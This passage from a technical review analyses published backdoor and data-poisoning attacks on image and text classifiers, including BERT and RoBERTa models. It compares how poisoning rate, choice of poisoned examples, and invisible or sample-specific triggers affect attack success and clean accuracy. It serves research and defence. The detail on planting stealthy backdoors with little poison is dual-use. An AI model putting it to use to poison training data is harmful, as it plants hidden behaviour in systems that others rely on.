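To test the bound, Yu and colleagues poisoned 1,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 airplane images in CIFAR-10, using nine kinds of change. The faintest was a fixed pattern of random noise that altered each pixel value by 8 levels. The table gives the results for this noise and the averages over all nine.

| Poisoned airplanes | Class rate | Faint noise: accuracy | Faint noise: accuracy on airplanes | Average of nine: accuracy | Average of nine: accuracy on airplanes |
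|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 92% | 91% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 91% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 91% | 90% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 89.4% | 88.1% |

With faint noise, the overall error rose from 8% to 10%, a much smaller increase than the bound's factor allows for.

The backdoor probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. Three of the nine changes blended each airplane with a random picture from another class, which gives the network no fixed pattern to learn as a trigger. Yet as the number of poisoned images rose from 1,000 to 4,000, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points under these three changes, compared with 1.7 points under the other six.

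The loss of clean examples better explains the drop in accuracy on airplanes. By the last row, only 1,000 unaltered airplane images remained, one-fifth of the original number, and accuracy on airplanes had fallen by three points. That is a modest drop for losing so many clean images, probably because the network can still learn what airplanes look like from faintly noisy ones.

But this can't explain most of the overall drop. Airplanes are a tenth of the test set, so a three-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. The other 1.7 points lost under faint noise must come from the nine classes whose training images were unmodified. Yu and colleagues rounded their figures to whole points, but rounding can't account for the discrepancy. If anything, having fewer clean airplanes should help the other classes, because the network would be less likely to mistake a bird or a ship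 for an airplane.

Some of the drop may be variation between training runs. For 1,000 poisoned airplanes and the 8-level version of their own trigger, Yu and colleagues report accuracy as 90% in one table and 92% in another. But chance alone seems unlikely to explain the drop, because accuracy fell under eight of the nine changes. They didn't report the natural control, which would be to delete the same airplanes and retrain.

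Their CIFAR-100 results are similarly puzzling. Accuracy was 76% without poison and 72% after they poisoned 400 of the 500 images in one class. That class is 1% of the test set, so misclassifying all of it would lower accuracy by less than a point. In another run with a fainter trigger and 300 poisoned images, accuracy was 71% even though the attack had an ASR of only 4%. Neither the backdoor nor the lost examples can account for these drops, so the poisoned and unpoisoned networks may have differed in some other way.

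### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to classify and add only the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues argue that dirty-label attacks work with few examples because mislabelled images, such as a truck labelled "bird", are about as hard as examples can be. They looked for target-class images that a pretrained network represented very differently from the rest of the class. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, instead chose images that a network often learned and then forgot during training, and also considered which wrong classes it confused them with.

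The table compares random selection with the most successful selection rule in each experiment, so it shows the best case for selection. The first six rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for CIFAR-100. "Colour reduction" is a nearly invisible trigger that rounds the colours in an image to fewer shades.

| Study | Trigger | Poisoned images (class rate) | ASR: random | ASR: selected | Clean accuracy: random | Clean accuracy: selected |
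|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Faint stripes | 250 (5%) | 50.28% | 81.65% | 94.69% | 94.93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Faint stripes | 1,000 (20%) | 78.45% | 90.49% | 94.59% | 94.34% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Patch | 500 (10%) | 37.24% | 82.13% | 94.42% | 94.98% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Blended | 500 (10%) | 53.41% | 84.88% | 94.90% | 94.38% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Colour reduction, blue only | 500 (10%) | 1.37% | 82.54% | 94.51% | 94.58% |
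| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Colour reduction, all colours | 500 (10%) | 1.16% | 83.88% | 94.95% | 94.59% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues | Patch | 100 (20%) | 7.49% | 80.48% | 77.86% | 78.25% |

With faint stripes, poisoning 250 well-chosen, hard images worked slightly better than poisoning 1,000 random ones. Clean-label attacks therefore need more poison when the images are chosen at random, but this is much less true when the attacker picks hard ones.

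The two colour-reduction rows also help separate the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy from the effect of losing examples. In each row, both networks trained on 500 images altered by the same trigger. One learned almost no backdoor and the other learned a strong one, yet their clean accuracy differed by no more than 0.36 points, well within the 0.7 points that chance could produce on CIFAR-10. The two sets of 500 images were different, so this isn't a perfect control, but it makes it unlikely that the backdoor itself greatly reduces clean accuracy.

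A smaller drop in accuracy could be confined to the target class and barely change the overall figure. If a clean-label attack lowered accuracy on that class by five points and didn't affect the other nine, overall accuracy would fall by only half a point. This could plausibly happen when an attack poisons hard examples. These may teach a network to recognise unusual airplanes, for example, and a network that fits them by using the trigger may not learn the features it needs to do so. Neither study of selection reports accuracy on the target class.

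The ASRs are reported to two decimal places but can vary widely between experiments. For 500 randomly chosen images with the patch, Wu, Sun and colleagues report 37.24% in one experiment and 20.47% in another. Selecting which images to poison also doesn't make every attack effective. When Nguyen and colleagues put a patch on 300 images of one traffic sign, a fifth of the images in its class, ASR was about 6% with random images and at most 21% with selected ones.

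An attacker who also optimises the trigger can need very few images. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with an existing attack, Narcissus, and 25 CIFAR-10 images. ASR averaged 13% with easy images, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones. Wu, Sun and colleagues got 96% with two images, and clean accuracy was 95.10%, about the same as without poison. However, Narcissus builds its trigger to look like the target class to a network, so the trigger might also fool some unpoisoned networks. Measuring ASR on an unpoisoned network would show how much of the 96% came from the two images.

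Choosing which images to poison can also make the trigger harder for people to see. Wu, Sun and colleagues put a dark patch on images that were already dark in that spot. ASR was 21.33%, compared with 20.47% for random selection, and clean accuracy was 94.17%, compared with 94.50%, so the better camouflage did not clearly reduce either.

### The same pattern in text

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10% of the whole training set. They used biblical English as the trigger and had software rewrite target-class texts in that style, starting with the texts that a trained classifier was least likely to label correctly. Their datasets were film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (SST2), and online comments labeled hateful or clean (HateSpeech).

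Clean accuracy stayed near 90% on all three datasets at every poisoning rate. ASR rose with the rate, but by very different amounts across datasets. On IMDB, it was close to 100% once 1% or 2% of the data was poisoned. On HateSpeech, it was zero at 0.5% and only about 60% at 10%. On both HateSpeech and SST2, ASR rose more slowly above 5%.

The number of poisoned texts explains part of this. IMDB has 22,500 training texts and HateSpeech has 7,703, so a 2% rate means 450 poisoned texts in IMDB and about 154 in HateSpeech. But poisoning 10% of HateSpeech, or 770 texts, still had less effect than poisoning 450 IMDB reviews. The reviews are about thirteen times as long as the HateSpeech comments, so each one gives the network much more of the style to learn from in training and to react to at test time.

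IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so a drop in accuracy of about half a point would stand out from sampling error. HateSpeech has only 2,000 test comments and SST2 has 1,821, so a drop of nearly two points could go unnoticed on either.

Kirci and Gursoy also compared random and selected texts at a 2% rate, using four kinds of network, three datasets and four triggers. ASR averaged 42% with random texts and 68% with the hardest ones. Some of the networks had clearly trained badly. One RoBERTa model had a clean accuracy of 49.9% on a binary task, and several others all scored 86.0% on HateSpeech with an ASR of zero, as they would if they gave every comment the more common label. Without the RoBERTa results, the averages are 50% and 70%, so selection still helps. Selection made little difference to the LSTM, an older type of network that they trained from scratch, where the averages were 58% and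 61%.

Accuracy can also drop when an attack fails. With the biblical style and randomly chosen texts, a BERT model scored 86.0% on HateSpeech, compared with 90.4% without poisoning. But its ASR was zero, so a working backdoor can't have caused the drop.

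## Do invisible triggers that differ for every input cost more?

There is little clear evidence that varying a trigger's pixels from image to image lowers clean accuracy more than keeping them fixed. Even when the pixels vary, all the triggered images can share some other feature, and a network that detects this feature only has to learn a simple rule. Where sample-specific triggers do seem to lower clean accuracy more, the likelier causes are the network's failure to learn the triggers and differences in training between experiments.

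### What stays the same when the pixels vary

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to hide the same short string of text in each poisoned image, an attack known as ISSBA. The changes that encode the string differ from image to image. The researchers trained the network together with a decoder that reads the string. Since one decoder works on every image, the altered images must share some detectable feature, which a classifier can also learn to detect.

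Li and colleagues tested how specific the triggers were to their images by taking the change made for one test image and adding it to another. On photographs of objects, the borrowed trigger worked on 23.3% of images, compared with 99.5% for an image's own trigger. On faces, the borrowed trigger worked on 98.1% of images, so the method had produced something close to a fixed trigger. The researchers suggest that faces are similar enough for the network to learn a more general trigger.

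Even the object classifier seems to have learned a general rule. It gave the attacker's label to all 1,000 photographs from a different collection when the string was encoded in them. It did the same with images of random noise, but this is weaker evidence because an unpoisoned network might give most noise images a single label.

Nguyen and Tran (2021) used a single slight, smooth, randomly generated warp as the trigger for every poisoned image in *WaNet*. When they trained on clean and warped images alone, ASR was high, but a tool that searches for the smallest pattern producing the attacker's label found just a few scattered pixels. They concluded that the network was responding to pixel-level artefacts rather than the warp. Warping shifts the picture by fractions of a pixel, so the software averages neighbouring values, which may create the artefacts.

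In the earlier *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network, the generator, to make a different pattern for each image. The patterns are visible, often highly so according to Wu and colleagues, and Nguyen and Tran call them unnatural. A penalty on similar patterns forced the generator to vary them. With only that penalty, though, a pattern made for one image triggered the backdoor on almost any other, so the classifier had again learned something that all the patterns shared.

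### Does a more exact rule cost more?

To make their backdoors more specific, Nguyen and Tran added training examples with a wrong trigger and the correct label. In the input-aware attack, these images carry a pattern made for a different image. In WaNet, they carry the chosen warp with random noise added.

Training on wrong-trigger examples, which are images carrying another image's pattern, makes the rule more complex because the input-aware network has to detect whether a pattern matches its image, rather than only whether a generated pattern is present. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 88.16% of these images, up from about 10% without this training.

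Nguyen and Tran report that adding the wrong-trigger examples did not change performance on clean images or on correctly triggered ones, and they found much the same for WaNet. These are the most direct tests of whether a more exact rule lowers performance, because the rest of the attack stays the same. Neither test shows a drop, although a loss of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

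The network's accuracy on images with a wrong trigger was 88.16%, 6.5 points below its clean accuracy. Some of the extra mistakes may have happened because the trigger covered part of the image.

When Nguyen and Tran kept the wrong-trigger examples but dropped the penalty on similar patterns, the generator gave every image the same pattern. Identical images then had the attacker's label in some examples and the correct label in others, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 10%. Contradictory labels on a fifth of the examples wouldn't normally reduce a classifier to guessing, so the joint training of the two networks probably broke down.

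### Results in the original papers

All of these attacks used a poisoning rate of 10%. The fourth column gives the additional share of wrong-trigger examples.

| Attack | Dataset | Network | Wrong-trigger examples | ASR | Clean accuracy | Unpoisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | None | 99.5% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | VGG-16 | None | 98.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
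| ISSBA | MS-Celeb-1M, 100 faces | ResNet-18 | None | 100% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| ISSBA | MS-Celeb-1M, 100 faces | VGG-16 | None | 100% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 20% | 99.55% | 94.15% | Not given |
| WaNet | GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 20% | 98.78% | 98.97% | Not given |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 99.32% | 94.65% | Not given |
| Input-aware | GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 99.84% | 99.27% | Not given |

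For ISSBA, a drop in clean accuracy would have to reach about 1.0 point on the objects and 0.6 points on the faces to pass the 95% criterion. Both drops on the objects are well below that. The 0.8-point drop on the faces passes, but it didn't recur when Li and colleagues chose three other target classes, which gave clean accuracies of 97.3%, 97.6% and 97.2%, against 97.3% without poison. The fixed triggers they tested on the same faces and network reduced clean accuracy more, by 1.3 points for a white square and 1.6 for a nearly transparent one.

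ISSBA's trigger is hard for people to see, but it can change pixel values a lot. On the object images, the largest change to a pixel value was about 83 levels, compared with 23 for the nearly transparent square. A change that large is probably easy for the network to detect.

Nguyen and Tran tested the subtlety of WaNet's warp more directly. They explained the attack to 40 people, who still mistook 38.6% of warped traffic signs for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of signs with a patch. When the warp was weakened further, ASR fell but clean accuracy stayed stable. They attribute this to the network treating barely warped images as a minority of mislabelled data, which fits the theory that overlap harms the backdoor much more than it harms clean predictions.

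### Attacks that also control training

ISSBA changes only the training data. In the other two attacks, the attacker trains the network and hands over the finished model, which makes it much easier to keep clean accuracy high.

The input-aware attack randomly chooses, on each pass through the data, whether an image appears clean, with its own pattern or with another image's pattern. Nguyen and Tran trained for about 600 passes. With a 10% chance of each kind of pattern, an average image would appear about 480 times clean and 60 times with each kind. The network therefore trains on every clean image many times, and on triggered versions of nearly the whole training set. A data-only attack with a 10% poisoning rate permanently replaces 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the network never trains on the originals.

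This may be why clean accuracy stayed high even when Nguyen and Tran raised the chance of an image getting its own pattern to 50%. An attacker who controls training can also check clean accuracy and retrain if it is too low.

Researchers who study defences often need versions of attacks that only alter the training data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) both adapt WaNet in this way, altering the data before training starts. Results for "WaNet" in two papers can therefore come from quite different attacks.

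### The nominal poisoning rate leaves out altered data

WaNet's poisoning rate of 10% doesn't include the wrong-trigger examples, which are another 20% of the data, so about 15,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are altered at any point in training.

The gap between the nominal poisoning rate and the share of data altered can be even larger at low rates, depending on how experimenters set the number of wrong-trigger examples. Wu and colleagues list a ratio of two for WaNet and one for the input-aware attack, which apparently means two and one wrong-trigger examples per poisoned example. A nominal rate of 1% would then alter 3% of the data for WaNet and 2% for the input-aware attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* seems to fix the share of wrong-trigger examples at 20% of the data for WaNet and 10% for an attack called Dynamic, because at a nominal rate of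 50% only 30% and 40% of the data remain clean. With a fixed 20%, a nominal 1% WaNet attack would alter 21% of the training set.

In the same paper's experiments, clean accuracy fell once the nominal rate exceeded 30% for WaNet and 40% for Dynamic. If we count the extra examples, both thresholds equal half of the training set. The experiments used the paper's own defence, so the threshold may differ without it, but the match between the two attacks suggests that the total amount of altered data matters more than the nominal rate.

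A wrong-trigger example is still more useful for learning the normal task than a poisoned one, because its label is correct and a noisy warp hardly hides the object. Nguyen and Tran's network correctly classified 93.55% of test images with such warps, so similar training images can still help it learn to recognize a truck.

### The three attacks side by side

The BackdoorBench project page gives results for all three attacks on CIFAR-10, labelled as 1% poisoning. That label is almost certainly wrong, because the page's figures for the patch and Blended match, to two decimal places, those Wu and colleagues report for 10%. The drops below are relative to the same unpoisoned networks as before.

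| Network | ISSBA: ASR | ISSBA: drop (points) | Input-aware: ASR | Input-aware: drop (points) | WaNet: ASR | WaNet: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.86% | 1.02 | 98.26% | 3.23 | 89.73% | 2.65 |
| VGG-19 | 91.86% | 1.90 | 94.59% | 13.69 | 88.90% | 2.95 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 85.06% | 2.60 | 89.17% | 7.09 | 70.88% | 6.44 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.13% | 2.64 | 94.41% | 2.36 | 73.81% | 2.21 |
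| EfficientNet-B3 | 24.40% | 8.93 | 94.96% | −5.32 | 7.93% | −7.04 |

ISSBA's results are the easiest to interpret because it alters only the data and uses the same training recipe as the patch and Blended. It lowers clean accuracy on all five networks by more than sampling error can explain. The drop is larger than Blended's on all five and larger than the patch's on three.

ISSBA's drop in clean accuracy grows steadily as ASR falls. It is smallest on PreAct-ResNet18, which learned the backdoor best, and largest on EfficientNet-B3, which hardly learned it. If storing a complicated rule reduced clean accuracy, the networks that stored it should have lost the most. The pattern makes more sense if poisoned images acted as mislabelled data when the network didn't detect their triggers, as probably happened with the small patches. Blended gave EfficientNet-B3 just as many false labels, but the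 network learned the trigger and lost no clean accuracy. These are single runs on five very different networks, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The drops for the other two attacks, WaNet and the input-aware attack, are much less informative because Wu and colleagues trained those networks differently. For the data-only attacks, they gradually lowered the learning rate, which usually raises accuracy. For these two, they scheduled the first reduction after 100 passes through the training data, but they also list 100 passes as the length of training on CIFAR-10. If both settings applied, the learning rate never fell. Nguyen and Tran trained for much longer and lowered the learning rate several times. On the same dataset and type of network, their clean accuracy was 4.0 points higher for the input-aware attack and 2.9 points higher for WaNet.

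One defence on the project page removes suspicious training examples and trains a new network from scratch, this time with a falling learning rate. For the patch, Blended and ISSBA, the new PreAct-ResNet18 was 1.3 to 3.3 points less accurate on clean images than the original. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, it was about 0.7 points more accurate, although both backdoors still had an ASR of about 90%. On VGG-19, clean accuracy under the input-aware attack rose from 77.69% to 87.22%, with an ASR of 84.71%. Most of the original 13.69-point drop therefore wasn't necessary for a working backdoor.

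The negative drops on EfficientNet-B3 probably have the same cause, since the alternative recipe seems to have suited that network better.

Wu and colleagues found one hint that sample-specific rules are harder to learn when they measured sharpness, or how steeply a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. On triggered images, the loss could be very sharp for all three attacks, while several fixed triggers had a flatter loss than clean images. However, the loss was also very sharp for the plain patch, so sharpness doesn't reliably separate complex rules from simple ones. WaNet's loss was sharp on clean images too. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor may affect how the network learns clean data, but the different training schedule could also be the cause.

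### Low poisoning rates

The success of sample-specific triggers still depends on the poisoning rate. When Wu and colleagues raised that rate from 0.1% to 10% without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) rose steadily for most attacks.

ISSBA can work at poisoning rates well below 10%. Li and colleagues got an ASR above 95% on both of their datasets at a 2% rate, which is 2,000 images in the object dataset and about 600 in the face dataset. Clean accuracy hardly changed as they raised the rate further. The input-aware attack also kept high clean accuracy and a high ASR when only 2.5% of images carried their own pattern, though its wrong-trigger examples increased the total number of modified images.

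*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) optimises its triggers for individual images and works at a lower poisoning rate, reaching an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images (500) poisoned. Clean accuracy was 90.58%, which the paper reports as within 1–2% of unpoisoned models across four datasets. A drop of one or two points would be surprisingly large for so little poison, since Blended lost only 0.14 points at the same rate. A failure to detect some of the triggers couldn't explain it either, because the network responded to all of them. If the drop on CIFAR-10 really is that large and the unpoisoned network was trained in the same way, this would be the best evidence yet that making triggers sample-specific in itself lowers clean accuracy.

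## When does poisoning clearly lower clean accuracy?

Poisoning lowers clean accuracy most clearly in clean-image attacks, which change only labels, because ordinary test images can contain the trigger. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, give the example of an attacker who relabels every training photograph taken on a cloudy day. If the false label is "bird", the network may learn that a cloudy sky means "bird" and misclassify unaltered, cloudy photographs of trucks.

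In this attack, unlike one with a corner patch, the ordinary rule and the backdoor assign different labels to the same real photograph. The network could still classify these photographs correctly if it memorised the relabelled pictures individually, but then it wouldn't have learned the backdoor. The overlap between clean and poisoned data is extreme here because every training example with the feature has the attacker's label.

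A short calculation gives the size of the loss. Call a test image a natural carrier if it has the feature without any alteration and belongs to a class other than the target. Suppose natural carriers are a share $s$ of the test set, and poisoning lowers the network's accuracy on them from $a_0$ to $a_1$ without affecting other images. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy drop} = 100\,s\,(a_0 - a_1) \;\le\; 100\,s\,a_0 \ \text{points}.$$

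Training and test images usually come from the same source, so $s$ roughly equals the share of training images that the attacker relabelled. Relabelling 10% of the training set should therefore lower clean accuracy by at most about 10 points, and relabelling 0.5% by at most about half a point. The factor $a_0$ makes this limit slightly lower, because poisoning can't reduce accuracy on images the network already got wrong.

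Mistakes on images that naturally contain the trigger count against clean accuracy, because researchers measure it on the whole unaltered test set. Although these images aren't strictly clean inputs, users would encounter them in ordinary use, so the mistakes also matter in practice.

### Relabelling 2% to 5% of CIFAR-10

Rong and colleagues used a less visible feature than clouds. They computed a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom right corner of each image and treated the images with the highest sums as carriers. At test time, an attacker can add the feature to any other image by slightly changing that corner. They therefore report two success rates, one for natural carriers and one for altered images.

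With 5% of the whole training set poisoned, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's label to 89.9% of natural carriers and 48.2% of altered images. A small vision transformer gave it to 62.7% and 39.1%, respectively.

Whenever the network gives a natural carrier the attacker's label, it makes an error on the ordinary test set. About a tenth of the images with the feature should already belong to the target class, so natural carriers make up about 4.5% of the test set. The ResNet-20 therefore mislabels about $0.899 \times 4.5\% = 4.0\%$ of test images through the backdoor. An unpoisoned network would have got a few of these wrong anyway, so clean accuracy probably drops by a little under four points.

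When Rong and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 2% to 5%, both success rates rose and clean accuracy fell. Their success rates suggest that the fall was larger than the "quite slight" one they describe. Even if natural carriers had failed as often at 2% poisoning as at 5%, the higher poisoning rate would have added about 2.4 points of error, well above the 0.7 points that chance could produce on CIFAR-10.

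At 2%, most altered images failed to activate the backdoor, but natural carriers still often activated it. The network therefore made extra mistakes on ordinary images even though the attacker could seldom trigger the backdoor on purpose. When Rong and colleagues optimised the weights in their sum, natural carriers activated the backdoor less often and altered images more often. This suggests that attack success and the loss of clean accuracy can change separately, at least to some extent.

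### Did a better trigger break the trade-off?

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to find a natural feature that a network learns easily. In most of their datasets, the feature involved colour. They relabelled the training images that showed the feature most strongly and used the generator to add it to other images at test time.

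Xu and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, plotting attack success against clean accuracy. In the conference version of their paper, the earlier methods had an average attack success rate of 50.9% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.6 points at a 10% poisoning rate. The new attack had an average success rate of 92.1% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points at a 0.5% poisoning rate.

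The new attack does far better on that plot, so the claim to have broken the trade-off is fair in that sense. But both drops in clean accuracy are close to the maximum of one point for each 1% of images relabelled. The new attack needed a twentieth of the poison, and its drop was about a fourteenth as large, so each relabelled image did roughly the same damage as before, or slightly more.

The revised version by Xu and colleagues also reports clean accuracies that allow the same calculation for single datasets. The last three drops are approximate because the unpoisoned accuracies come from a separate experiment.

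| Attack and data | Share relabelled | ASR | Drop (points) | Drop per 1% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, six datasets | 10% | 50.9% | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| New attack, six datasets | 0.5% | 92.1% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| New attack, CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 100% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| New attack, CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 96.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FLIP (an earlier method), CIFAR-10 | 3% | 86.3% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The small drops average 0.6 percentage points. If the errors on the six datasets are independent, random variation in the test images alone gives this average a margin of error of about a third of a point. The accuracy lost per 1% of images relabelled could therefore range from about half a point to nearly two points. The evidence is consistent with an unchanged loss per relabelled image, but it can't rule out a moderate reduction.

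The choice of denominator matters little here. The conference version defines the poisoning rate over the whole training set but also mentions 0.5% "per source class", meaning each class other than the target. The revised version defines it over all images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is 250 images by the first definition and 225 by the other two. The difference is smaller on datasets with more classes.

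The comparison with earlier methods depends more on which results are averaged. Xu and colleagues report that those methods failed on MNIST, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, so the average includes attacks that lowered clean accuracy and achieved little. On CIFAR-10 alone, earlier work had already reached an attack success rate of 99.4% with a 1.7-point loss in clean accuracy, though only for images from one class.

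### Why the new attack needs so little poison

In the conference version of their paper, Xu and colleagues call the drop in clean accuracy "directly proportional" to the poisoning rate. In the revised version, they say only that higher rates go with larger drops and that the drop need not equal the rate. The revised wording is more accurate because the drop depends on how many natural carriers the network misclassifies and on whether accuracy also falls on other images.

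Two of the conditions that Xu and colleagues set for a good trigger help explain the loss of clean accuracy. The first is separability, meaning that a network can easily distinguish images with the feature from images without it. The network can then learn the backdoor from fewer false labels, and its mistakes should be confined to images that naturally contain the feature. The second is irrelevance, meaning that the feature has little to do with the features that identify the ordinary classes. Relabelling trucks with a certain tint should then do little harm to the network's ability to recognise trucks in general. Even when a trigger meets both conditions, the test set still includes images that naturally contain the feature, and the backdoor can cause the network to misclassify them.

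A bound in the revised version shows how success and cost are connected. Let $\delta$ be the share of natural carriers that the poisoned network does not assign to the target class, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much the attacker's altered images differ from natural carriers. Xu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{ASR} \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon.$$

The bound guarantees a high ASR only if $\delta$ is small, but then the network misclassifies nearly every natural carrier, and the loss in clean accuracy is close to the ceiling. The attacker can reduce that loss by choosing a rarer feature, provided the network still learns it.

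An attack can also succeed more often than the bound guarantees, because the feature is usually weaker in the relabelled training images than in the images that the generator alters at test time. Turner and colleagues got a similar benefit by training with a faint trigger and testing with a strong one. Strengthening the test trigger can raise ASR without changing clean accuracy, because the network's weights stay the same.

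At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 45 relabelled images, the new attack had an ASR of 98.5% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, poisoning can lower clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect. On CIFAR-100, the same rate gave an ASR of only 45.9%, while a rate of 0.5% gave 92.1%.

Xu and colleagues also tested tasks in which the network predicts numbers or outlines objects instead of choosing a class. When it predicted an image's colour and brightness, its mean squared error on clean images rose from 0.0128 without poison to 0.0141 at 1% poison and 0.0156 at 3%. When it outlined objects, the error rose from 0.211 to 0.214 and 0.217 at the same rates. In both tasks, tripling the poisoning rate from 1% to 3% roughly doubled the increase in error.

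### Six doses of false labels

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) tested the proportional loss in more detail in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. Their attack, FLIP, works even though no training image contains the trigger. They first trained networks on data poisoned by an ordinary dirty-label attack, then kept the images unaltered and searched for false labels that would change a network's weights in a similar way. In the main experiments, they tried to make the network classify trucks with the trigger as deer.

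The table shows their results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The triggers were a faint wave pattern across the whole image, a patch in each of the four corners, and three altered pixels. The third column gives the ceiling for a network with 92.4% accuracy.

| Labels changed | Share of training set | Ceiling (points) | Wave: ASR | Wave: drop | Patches: ASR | Patches: drop | Pixels: ASR | Pixels: drop |
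|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 0.28 | 12.4% | 0.12 | 28.4% | 0.15 | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 0.55 | 54.9% | 0.29 | 95.3% | 0.49 | 6.0% | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.92 | 87.2% | 0.65 | 99.6% | 0.93 | 10.8% | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.85 | 99.4% | 1.70 | 99.5% | 1.72 | 21.2% | 2.57 |
| 1,500 | 3% | 2.77 | 99.8% | 2.51 | 99.9% | 2.61 | 29.9% | 3.65 |

For the wave and the patches, the drop in clean accuracy approaches the ceiling as the attack begins to work. With only 150 false labels, the drop is about half the ceiling, and the attack mostly fails. The network may have memorised some of those labels without applying them to similar test images.

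The three-pixel trigger has the lowest ASR and the largest drop in clean accuracy at every dose, and the drop always exceeds the ceiling. Some of the extra mistakes must therefore be on images unlike the relabelled ones. This is probably because the relabelled images had no shared feature that the network could easily isolate, so the false labels blurred the boundaries between classes more widely. As with ISSBA, the weakest backdoor came with the largest drop, so storing the backdoor is unlikely to be the cause.

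The drops in clean accuracy on other datasets were also below the ceiling. With the wave trigger and 1,500 false labels, two networks lost 2.3 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, where the ceilings are 2.4 and 2.5. On Tiny ImageNet, the same number of false labels is only 1.5% of the 100,000 training images, and the drop was 0.67 points, below a ceiling of 0.92.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the 3% wave attack on CIFAR-10 with three seeds. Clean accuracy fell 3.1 points, from 92.57% to 89.47%, and the attack success rate was 99.7%. An attack that made the network classify dogs as cats left clean accuracy at 89.33%.

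Dey and Islam ran the patch attack with one corner patch instead of four. Their attack success rate was 32.4%, far below the published 99.9%, but clean accuracy was 89.94%, almost the same as the published 89.91%. This makes sense if the false labels cause the drop in clean accuracy, regardless of how well the trigger works.

### Averages can hide the loss in one class

Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels in the truck attack were on pictures of trucks. Those pictures make up 2.6% of the training set but 26% of its trucks. By the same reasoning, accuracy on ordinary trucks could fall by up to about 26 percentage points.

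In an appendix to the revised version, Xu and colleagues report that FLIP reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points in the source class, the class the attack is designed to get misclassified. That class is a tenth of the test set, so it accounts for 1.33 of the 1.7 points. The other nine classes lost about 0.4 points on average.

With 1,000 test images per class and 94% accuracy, a drop has to reach about two points to stand out from chance. The source class's drop of 13.3 points is far larger. Xu and colleagues report a drop of at most 0.5 points in any class under their own attack, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Their attack relabels images from all nine other classes, so we expect each class to lose little accuracy. If an attacker relabels 0.5% of each class, no class should lose much more than half a point.

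The same problem is worse in multi-label classification, where a network lists every kind of object in an image. In *Clean-image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used a combination of objects as the trigger. For example, they removed the label "car" from training images with both a person and a car, so that the network would overlook cars whenever people were present.

The measure of clean performance was mean average precision, or mAP. It is the average, over all categories, of a score for how well the network ranks images that contain the object above images that don't. On VOC07, a set of photographs with 20 categories, relabelling 5% of the training images reduced one network's mAP from 95.2 to 93.7. On COCO, which has 80 categories, relabelling 1.5% reduced it from 90.0 to 89.5. Among images with the trigger that an unpoisoned network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded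 on 88% for VOC07 and 89% for COCO.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves the model's normal function, without reporting mAP for the category they attacked. A 1.5-point drop averaged over 20 categories could be a 30-point drop in one category, and a half-point drop averaged over 80 categories could be a 40-point drop in one.

Xu and colleagues do report it. They repeated this attack on VOC07 and the similar VOC12 at a 5% poisoning rate, trying every suitable source category, and compared it with their own attack.

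| Dataset | Attack | ASR | mAP, all categories | mAP, source category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | Object combination | 87.5% | 91.8 | 74.8 |
| VOC07 | Generated trigger | 67.5% | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| VOC12 | Object combination | 85.2% | 91.3 | 72.6 |
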